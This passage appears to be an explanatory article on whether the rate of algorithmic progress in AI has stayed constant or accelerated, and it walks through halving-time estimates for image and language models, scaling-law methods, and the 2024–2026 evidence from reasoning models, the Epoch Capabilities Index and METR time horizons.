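# Whether algorithmic progress in AI has been constant or has accelerated, and what reasoning models show

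## What algorithmic progress is and how its rate is measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Better algorithms, training methods and data all contribute to it, and some researchers prefer the name software progress because data is not an algorithm. Studies of image and language models up to 2023 mostly described a constant rate of progress, with the computation needed for a given performance shrinking by the same proportion every year. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem in a long written chain of thought before it answers. Other laboratories followed with their own reasoning models, and on several measures AI capability has risen faster since 2024 than before. This raises the question of whether algorithmic progress also sped up,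 continued at its old pace, or never had a single pace.

The answer matters most to forecasters, because extrapolating a trend at the wrong rate puts future capabilities at the wrong date. Suppose a laboratory will be able to afford some capability once the computation it requires has fallen a thousandfold. That takes 6.3 years if the requirement falls threefold each year and three years if it falls tenfold, and published estimates of the rate spread more widely than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gave a real example in February 2026. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of when artificial general intelligence will arrive originally had a median date of around 2050, and the writer Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. Faster progress also means that a capability only the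 largest laboratories can afford comes within reach sooner for smaller companies, or for people who would misuse it.

### Scaling curves and what an innovation does to them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with ten billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. If developers keep the training method the same and use more compute, performance improves in a fairly regular way. A plot of performance against compute is called a scaling curve. With a suitable measure of performance, and compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the compute by ten, the curve is close to a straight line.

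An innovation, such as a new network architecture or a cleaner dataset, moves this curve to the left, so that the same performance takes less compute. It also raises performance at any given level of compute, and the slope of the curve links the two effects. If scores on a test rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, gaining 5 points takes √10, or about 3.2, times as much compute. A new method that adds 5 points at every level therefore cuts the compute needed for a given score by that factor. If the curve were twice as steep, the same 5 points would be worth a factor of only 1.8. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the uncertainty in their estimate of algorithmic progress to uncertainty about the slope.

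The size of the leftward shift is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, without the innovation, and measure its performance.
2. Do the same with compute C and the innovation.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the second result.
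4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. This number applies only to the test used to measure it. Teaching a model to use a calculator might raise its arithmetic score as much as five times the training compute would. Davidson and colleagues warn that this does not make the calculator as useful overall, since extra training compute tends to help with many tasks.

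Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated its growth for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. Training compute grew by a factor of 300,000 and efficiency by an estimated factor of 25, so effective compute grew by a factor of 7.5 million. Hernandez and Brown interpreted this as the growth in compute a developer would have needed to reach the same results by scaling up 2012 methods, with some tuning but no new ideas. They called this part of their work speculative.

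A single number can describe the gain at every amount of compute only if the old and new curves are parallel, which they need not be. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. When f(C) changes with C, the innovation is scale-dependent, and a statement such as "this method is ten times more efficient" is meaningful only for a specified amount of compute.

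### What "constant" means, and three kinds of acceleration

Researchers usually quote the rate of algorithmic progress as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. The same number of months is the doubling time of effective compute when training compute stays fixed. To turn it into a yearly factor, raise 2 to the power of 12 divided by the months:

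yearly factor = 2^(12/months)

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 16 months, it falls by a factor of 2^0.75, or 1.68, each year. With a halving time of eight months, the yearly factor is 2^1.5, or 2.83, and with four months it is 8. Cutting the halving time in half squares the yearly factor, so a difference of a few months matters much more when the halving time is short.

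A constant rate here means that the compute needed for a task shrinks exponentially, by the same proportion each year. If a task takes 1,000 units of compute and the halving time is a year, it takes 500 the next year, then 250, then 125. The absolute savings get smaller, but the compute figures form a straight line when plotted over time on a logarithmic axis.

"Acceleration" can mean at least three departures from that line. A level jump is a one-time gain, after which the old rate resumes. On a logarithmic plot, the line steps up and then runs parallel to its old course. A slope change is a lasting move to a new constant rate, which puts a kink in the line. In the third case, the rate keeps rising, so the line curves upward and no single number describes the rate. The table gives an invented example of each, showing efficiency relative to year 0. Every series doubles once a year until year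 2.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (2× a year) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Level jump (extra 5× in year 3) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Slope change (4× a year from year 3) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Rising rate (3×, 4×, 5×, 6×) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 240 | 1,440 |

The level jump looks like the biggest change soon after the break, although it has the least effect on the long-run forecast. An analyst who averaged over years 2 to 4 would find a twentyfold gain in the jump series, or about 4.5 times a year, and might well conclude that the rate had more than doubled. A few more years of data would show that it had not. To look for acceleration in AI capabilities, Ho and colleagues fit a line with one breakpoint and compare the slopes on either side. In such a fit, a jump can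 look like a change of slope unless the line is also allowed to step up at the break.

### Catch-up, the frontier and rising capability

Most measurements of algorithmic progress track how much less compute a later model needs to match what an earlier model could already do. Hernandez and Brown could measure progress only from AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Their measurement therefore left out the advances that had made AlexNet possible, which they suspected were the larger part of algorithmic progress. As an illustration, they imagined scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it could play Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo. They thought this could easily have taken a thousand times the compute or more, and measuring the compute needed to match earlier results would not capture that gain.

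Catch-up progress can also be faster than progress at the frontier. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the compute. This greatly reduces the compute needed for an existing capability, but someone has to train the larger model first, and distillation alone does not produce capabilities beyond that model's.

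A second confusion is between rising efficiency and rising capability. The best available models improve both because algorithms get better and because companies spend more. On the earlier test, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. If training compute grows fourfold a year, close to the historical pace for notable models, and efficiency grows threefold, the best score rises by about 6 + 4.8 = 10.8 points a year. If companies then raise their spending so that compute grows tenfold a year, the score rises by 14.8 points a year. A chart of benchmark results would show a clear acceleration, even though the rate of algorithmic progress had not changed. A faster trend in capability is therefore a reason to look for faster algorithmic progress, but establishing it requires first subtracting the contribution of compute.

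### Two ways to estimate the rate

One method is to choose a level of performance and fit a trend to the models that reach it with the least training compute. Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where a model had to have the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. They trained later architectures from scratch, mostly with public code, and counted the FLOP each had used by the time it reached that score. They included in the trend only models that needed fewer FLOP than every earlier one, and found that the compute required halved every 16 months.

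This approach assumes very little about how performance depends on compute, but its results are sensitive to the choice of threshold and the number of data points. An easy threshold makes algorithmic progress look slow, because early models can reach it with a modest increase in compute. With a hard threshold, an early model might need almost any amount of compute, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the choice could change the result by around a factor of ten. Sparse data can distort the result even more. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around five times less training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold saving in a month implies a saving of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

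The alternative is to fit a statistical model of performance, compute and date to many AI models at once, including those that were never the cheapest or the best. Erdil and Besiroglu did so for image classifiers. In their equation the logarithm of effective compute is

a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(training compute)

with a similar expression for data. The fit supplies b and c, and a year of progress is then worth as much as multiplying the compute by e^(b/c). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, adapted the approach to text. They started from a known scaling law,

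L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the date. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

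A fit of this kind uses far more of the evidence, but its equation limits the patterns it can show. If the equation assumes a constant rate, the fit will produce one even if the true rate changed. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their equation could not detect short speed-ups or slowdowns, and they added a separate test that compared the rate before and after a chosen year. The equation also uses the date to represent the quality of methods, which assumes that all laboratories knew the same things at the same time. Epoch AI concedes that this is false. And because compute and algorithms improved together over the whole period, it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed.

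In their 2025 work, Ho and colleagues worked around this last difficulty. They first measured the slope of the scaling curve within families of models that share a recipe but differ in size, such as Meta's LLaMA 2, and then calculated how far above or below that slope all other models lie. This gives a separate figure for each model's algorithmic quality, which they can track over time.

None of these methods deals well with post-training, the training that follows pre-training on large bodies of text and shapes a model's behaviour and skills. Most of what is new about reasoning models comes from this stage. The 2024 language study excluded it by design. Later estimates include some of it, but Epoch AI judges that none captures it fully, because companies publish so little about the compute they use for it.

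### What a reasoning model is

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model with broad knowledge from pre-training. Its developers then give it a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming exercises, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) notes that OpenAI has not published exactly how o1 works, though OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* describes an algorithm that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. The Chinese company DeepSeek has been more open about its model, R1. According to an Epoch AI essay on reasoning models, DeepSeek rewarded R1 only for correct final answers, not for good intermediate steps, and the model still developed long, useful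 chains of reasoning. The essay cites Ege Erdil's estimate that this stage cost DeepSeek about $1 million, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model. Successful chains of thought can also be used to train later models, including ones that do not reason at length.

OpenAI's o1 writes a hidden chain of thought before it answers. A language model performs a new computation for every token it writes, so thousands of tokens of reasoning greatly increase inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering. Earlier models could also reason step by step when asked, using about ten times the normal inference compute by Davidson and colleagues' estimate, but Epoch AI describes sharply diminishing returns from longer chains. OpenAI reported that o1's performance improved consistently with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent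 thinking. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) describes this as a possible shift from scaling training compute alone to scaling training and inference compute together. The usual scaling curve plots performance against training compute alone, so a reasoning model can land well above it partly because it uses more compute for each answer.

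## The case for a steady rate

The idea that algorithmic progress is steady comes mainly from three studies published between 2020 and 2024, none of which covers a model released after 2023. Two deal with image recognition and one with language. In the earliest, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, and in the later two it halved every eight or nine months. Supporters of a steady rate can also point out that even the transformer, the invention behind today's language models, contributed only as much as about two years of ordinary progress, and that some older fields of computing improved at an even pace for decades.

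### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Their copy of AlexNet took 266 teraflop/s-days to train, where one teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day. EfficientNet-b0, an architecture from 2019, took 6. Hardware improved less over the same period. According to *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's summary of the study, Moore's law (a doubling of computing power per dollar every two years) would have made the same training 11 times cheaper.

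Five architectures held the efficiency record in turn after AlexNet. The table splits each one's saving into the part from making fewer passes through the training images and the part from using less compute per pass. A per-pass figure below 1 means a pass took more compute than AlexNet's. The last column, calculated from the publication years, gives the saving that an exact 16-month halving time would have produced.

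| Architecture | Year | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving | Steady 16-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× | 2.8× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× | 13× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× | 13× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× | 23× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× | 38× |

The total saving stays within a factor of 1.6 of the trend, though its source varied between models. GoogLeNet needed far fewer passes over the training data but used more than twice as much compute on each. ShuffleNet gained mostly by using less compute per pass. Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas for the overall gain, including sparser connections within the network, batch normalisation (which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range), residual connections (which let signals skip layers)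 and automated searches for better architectures. They could not determine exactly how much each idea contributed. They reported that most researchers found the gains surprisingly large and regular.

However, the rate looks steady only over several years. No architecture in the sample needed less compute than GoogLeNet until 2017, when the compute required fell almost fivefold in one year.

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate would depend heavily on the level of accuracy they chose, so they made a rough check at the level of ResNet-50, a stronger model from 2015 that had the right label among its five best guesses for 92.9% of images. The compute needed to match it fell tenfold in about four years, a halving time of 17 months. The compute a trained model needs to classify an image halved every 15 months at AlexNet's level and every 13 months at ResNet-50's, though they had far fewer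 data points for this measure.

Some training choices made a large difference to individual measurements. Changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) fell over time often improved a model's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the overall reduction in training compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. But the halving time depends on the logarithm of the overall reduction, so it would have been less than two months longer.

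### A statistical estimate for the same task

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the rate from 124 published image classifiers. Their measure of performance, P, is the share of test images for which a model's first guess is correct. Leaving out the random error, their equation is

P = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C and D are the logarithms of effective compute and effective data. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so predicted accuracy can approach 100% but never pass it. Since the equation multiplies the compute part by the data part, a model with very little data will score badly however much compute its developers use.

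In the fitted equation, C rises by 0.159 with each year of algorithmic progress, and by 0.154 when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by one. The time in which better algorithms do as much as a doubling of compute is therefore

ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 = 0.67 years

or about eight months. To allow for uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of their data. The average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

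This is much faster than 16 months, and they suggest two reasons. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy threshold, which tends to make algorithmic progress look slow. The other is that Hernandez and Brown ran old architectures on modern software, so AlexNet may have benefited from improvements its inventors did not have. Hernandez and Brown had themselves noted that their version of AlexNet probably started training from better initial values than the original.

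The easy threshold probably explains little of the gap. When Erdil and Besiroglu calculated halving times separately for each threshold, they got 7.7 months for 60% first-guess accuracy, which is slightly below AlexNet's 63%. The gap must come largely from the data and how each team counted compute. Even in the best-studied field, researchers agreed that progress was exponential but disagreed about its speed by almost a factor of two.

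### Language models from 2012 to 2023

In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. The information they needed was complete for 231 of the models, which dated from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English writing. Researchers had used both for years, so the scores of old and new models could be compared.

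The equation extends the scaling law described earlier by adding the date:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L, N and D again stand for error, parameters and training data. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra error from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from having too little data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two errors shrink as a model gets bigger or is trained on more text. The two exponentials are new, and they make the same two errors also shrink with time, at rates a and b, even if N and D stay the same. Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year.

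The halving time follows from comparing the effect of waiting with the effect of adding resources:

1. Doubling the data multiplies the data term by 2^(−β).
2. Waiting t years multiplies it by e^(−bt).
3. The two effects are equal when bt = β ln 2. Effective data therefore doubles every T_D = (β/b) ln 2 years.
4. By the same reasoning, effective parameters double every T_N = (α/a) ln 2 years.
5. The two growth rates add, so effective compute doubles every T_C years, where 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

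Ho and colleagues' central estimates were 0.068 for α, 0.004 for a, 0.040 for β and 0.036 for b. These give a doubling time of 11.8 years for effective parameters and 9.2 months for effective data, which combine to about 8.7 months for effective compute. Resampling their data gave a median of 8.4 months and a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Taken at face value, these figures imply that nearly all progress in language came from better use of data, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu found that most of the gain in images came from better use of compute. The split for language is uncertain, however, because neither a nor b is clearly different from zero on its own, and when resampling produced a high value for one, it tended to produce a low value for the other. The combined rate is more reliable than either part. "Better use of data" also includes having better data, since the equation does not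 distinguish a better algorithm from a cleaner set of documents.

The estimate of around eight months held up when Ho and colleagues changed the equation. They tried about 90 specifications and tested how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gave a median of 7.8 months. Their preferred version omits E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data, and restoring it gave 8.8 months. Adjusting for differences in vocabulary gave 8.0 months, and adjusting for similarities between models from the same paper gave 8.1.

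The exact rate remains uncertain, though. The pooled interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months. In the version that Ho and colleagues later presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the preferred equation gave 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. The median across all specifications in that version was 7.5 months, and the headline figure was still roughly eight.

Ho and colleagues also compared models directly, without using the equation. They picked three well-known language models and looked at how much compute later models used to reach similar scores. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for the level of Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher. These figures are in the same range as the statistical estimate, but they vary by a factor of 2.5 depending on the model chosen, and Ho and colleagues did not rely on them.

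Even a modest difference in the rate has a large effect on the total over nine years. Ho and colleagues extrapolated from their estimates that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. A steady halving time of 7.5 months produces almost exactly that total, whereas 8.4 months produces only about 7,400. Nobody has directly observed a saving of this size, in the dataset's models or elsewhere, and later experiments have challenged the figure.

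### Why the trend looks steady

The estimates for images and language are close, at 8.95 and 8.4 months. Efficiency seems to have improved at about the same pace in both, even though the tasks and most of the models are different. Ho and colleagues add a third field, citing a 2021 study by Florian Dorner of reinforcement learning on games and simulated robots. In that study, the amount of practice an algorithm needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months.

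This agreement is suggestive, but the intervals are so wide that the true rates could differ by a factor of two or more. The image and language estimates are also not fully independent, because Erdil and Besiroglu helped write the language study and its equation follows the same approach. Some other measurements do not match these estimates. Hernandez and Brown calculated that in 2017 the transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, a halving time of about six months. For Go, they estimated an eightfold reduction in compute in about a year, but they treated this as a different kind of case because it covered a short period and came mostly from one research group.

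A stronger reason to believe in a steady rate is that even very large innovations don't seem to have changed it. The transformer is the obvious test, because it was probably the invention before 2023 most likely to change the pace of progress. Google researchers introduced this architecture in 2017, and within a few years it had largely replaced recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time.

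Ho and colleagues measured the transformer's effect by adding a term to their equation that reduces the predicted error of every transformer by the same proportion. Their data included 103 transformers and 127 other models. The fitted reduction was only 4.6%, but error falls so slowly as compute rises that older architectures would have needed about 7.2 times as much compute to match a transformer (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). This compute-equivalent gain applies to models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest budgets at the time. At a thousandth of that compute, the gain was 6.6 times.

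The transformer, the field's best-known invention, reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2. If that requirement halves every 8.4 months, the transformer contributed about two years of average progress, or a fifth of all the gains over the nine years on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from other improvements, such as the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which showed developers how to divide their compute between a larger model and more training data. Epoch AI estimates that it contributed 8 to 16 months of progress.

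A steady trend in this sense can include many breakthroughs, provided they are fairly frequent and none is worth many years of progress. Whether the transformer fits this pattern depends on where in the interval its true gain lies. A gain of 3.3 times equals 14 months of progress at the average rate, while a gain of 45.7 times equals almost four years, which would be a considerable jump. To estimate how fast other architectures improved, Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to the non-transformers alone. The central estimate was 8.8 months, close to the overall rate, but with only half the data, the result was too noisy to be statistically significant.

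### Precedents outside machine learning

Hernandez and Brown suggested that algorithms might have an equivalent of Moore's law, with mixed-integer programming as a precedent. Companies use this method to solve planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send on a route. The mathematician Robert Bixby tested successive releases of commercial software on 1,892 such problems, using fixed hardware, and found that the software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. In a review of six areas of computing, Katja Grace likewise found that algorithms tended to improve in small steps that form a fairly smooth curve over several years.

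Hernandez and Brown point out weaknesses in this evidence. Bixby ran a company that sold one of the programs, so he had an incentive to show rapid progress. His measure also adds up the time spent on many problems of varying difficulty, which smooths out jumps on any one of them. The language study has a similar weakness, because it fits one trend to hundreds of models. Steady improvement also isn't universal. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson in which around half of all families of algorithms improved little or not at all.

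Growing investment could also keep progress steady even as ideas become harder to find. Hernandez and Brown cite research on Moore's law by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The growing workforce has made up for the falling productivity of each researcher. Private investment in AI start-ups also rose, from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown thought growing investment had probably helped to sustain algorithmic progress.

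On this account, the steady rate depends on research effort growing about as fast as ideas become harder to find. Progress would accelerate if effort grew much faster than that, and would slow if funding levelled off. OpenAI declined to predict whether the trend would last, and said it was an open question whether an algorithmic Moore's law exists.

### Why compute explains a growing share of the gains

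In both fields, algorithms account for a smaller share of the improvement in later models than in earlier ones, which seems at first to contradict a steady rate.

Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms is difficult because the effect of each depends on the other. If an analyst takes a model from 2012 and replaces its algorithms and its compute with those of 2018, one at a time, the improvement from the new algorithms depends on which the analyst replaces first. Both teams therefore used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order.

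The table shows some of the results for language. Its first column of percentages combines the contributions of larger models and more training data.

| Improvement | More parameters and data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to improved recurrent network (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-2 (2019) | 75% | 25% |
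| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 (2021) | 93% | 7% |

Across all the pairs they compared, Ho and colleagues attribute 5–40% of the gains to algorithms and the rest to scale. Erdil and Besiroglu find a similar shift for images. Algorithms explain 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only 30% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101, a successor to ResNet-50, to the much larger ViT-e.

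Algorithms' share of progress can fall without innovation slowing, because the share also depends on how fast compute grows. Suppose algorithms improve efficiency 2.8 times a year, so that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. If training compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms contribute 43% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If companies then increase compute tenfold a year, that share drops to 31%, even though researchers are innovating as fast as before. Ho and colleagues think something like this happened. They note that compute for large language models rose sharply around 2018 and 2019, as developers put more emphasis on scale.

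Ho and colleagues considered two other explanations. The transformer might have been a pivotal invention followed by only minor improvements, or the rate of innovation might have been in a long decline. Either would have slowed algorithmic progress in later years. The Shapley values could not have shown this slowdown, because they come from an equation that assumes a constant rate. Ho and colleagues instead used their separate comparison of the rate before and after a chosen year, and found no clear fall after the transformer's arrival. When they split the data at the start of 2018, progress was if anything slightly faster afterwards, though the test was too weak to rule out modest changes.

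## The case for an acceleration since 2024

None of the studies that found a steady rate includes a reasoning model. Since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, the best AI systems have improved much faster than before on several measures of capability, and the most detailed analysis links the change to reasoning models. Some people who know the field well also believe that algorithms are improving faster than before. But the estimated size of any acceleration in algorithmic progress depends heavily on assumptions about compute.

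### Two informed guesses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that algorithmic progress had "probably sped up significantly" since 2020. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he recalled that a 2020 paper from his team had put the rate at about 1.68 times a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months. He guessed that the rate was now "maybe ~4x/year", a halving time of six months.

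Amodei can see unpublished results from a leading laboratory, which is the main reason to take his guess seriously. He reports that every frontier company regularly finds ways to use its compute more efficiently. Many of these multiply efficiency by about 1.2, some by 2, and a few by 10.

However, Amodei's two figures measure different things. The 2020 estimate was for image classifiers, and he notes that it leaves out efficiency and hardware. Later in the essay he uses the fourfold figure for the yearly fall in the cost of a given level of performance, which is partly due to cheaper hardware. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.35 a year. Dividing a fourfold fall in cost by that factor leaves about a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, close to the rate Ho and colleagues estimated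 for language models up to 2023.

Amodei also applied his figure to 2023 and 2024, a period mostly before reasoning models existed. He described reinforcement learning on chains of thought as a separate development, a new kind of training that companies had begun to scale up. He said they had spent so little on it that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. If he is right, reasoning models would have added to a rate that was already about fourfold.

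Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made a similar guess in May 2025. It estimated that overall algorithmic progress had been about 4.5 times a year over the previous two years, a halving time of five and a half months, and was open to much higher figures. It argues that the usual estimate of threefold a year is based on how well models predict text, while reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without improving its ability to predict the next word. Progress in predicting text may even have slowed a little as companies focused on other things. Redwood says it arrived at 4.5 by "eyeballing" recent gains, and that a different choice of benchmarks would change the figure.

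### Faster growth in measured capability

Measurements of capability provide firmer evidence. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models score highly by doing well on difficult benchmarks, and that a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Researchers can therefore compare models that have no benchmarks in common. On the index's arbitrary scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

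According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the highest ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.85 times the earlier one, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. The analysis covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but the trend depends on only the 17 that set a new record.

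Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible breakpoints to find the date of the change. For each one, it fitted two straight lines that had to meet at the breakpoint, and it kept the pair with the smallest errors. This pair scored better than a single straight line on two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records, the pair scored better about 90% of the time on one measure and 80% on the other.

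An acceleration is likely, but its size is uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve in this analysis, so it could not say whether progress changed pace in 2024 or had been speeding up gradually.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure. It gives models tasks, mostly in software and research, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) stresses that the time horizon is not how long an AI system can work on its own.

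METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and recalculated the trend. The table shows how many days the best models' time horizon took to double, depending on the year the calculation starts. The last column converts the new figures into yearly growth.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
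| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The doubling time for time horizons gets shorter as the starting year of the trend gets later, for both sets of tasks. If time horizons had grown at a constant rate, the starting year would make little difference. The table probably understates the change, because the trend since 2019 includes the fast recent years.

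The exact rate depends on which tasks are used. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These revisions alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 34 days. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the rest.

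METR later found a mistake in its own calculation. To work out a time horizon, it fits a curve of the form

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Erdil and Besiroglu used. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, the software had been penalising large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. This raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so it exaggerated the trend. The correction, on 3 March 2026, reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

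This makes little difference to the doubling time. A 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling, and the horizon doubles about eight times in two years at a doubling time of 89 days. If the newest models lost 20% of their horizon and the oldest stayed the same, the doubling time would rise to roughly 92 days.

Other reasonable analytical choices would also lower the latest figures. METR found that using different curves to estimate horizons could reduce those of recent models by up to 35%. For Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. Errors in the estimated length of tasks might inflate the longest horizons by a similar amount. But even if the newest models' true horizons were half the published ones, the doubling time since 2024 would be about 100 days, still far shorter than the 196 days for the full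 series.

### Which trend best predicts later models

A curve can fit past data well and still be useless for forecasting. To deal with this problem, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves predicted models they had not yet been fitted to. The study, published in April, used four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
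- an index of mathematical ability, which combines results from several sets of competition and research-level problems
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for machine-learning problems.

For mathematics, Epoch AI estimated each model's ability from its answers to individual questions. It assumed that the probability of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. It used a similar equation for WeirdML, with adjustments for lucky guesses and for questions on which no model can get a perfect score.

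Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is capability, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Equation | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Separate a and b for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A possible jump and a possible change of slope |
| Line with a possible kink | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of slope |
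| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Progress speeds up in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Capability becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The test then imitated the position of a forecaster:

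1. Take only the models released up to an early date, such as June 2024 for the ECI.
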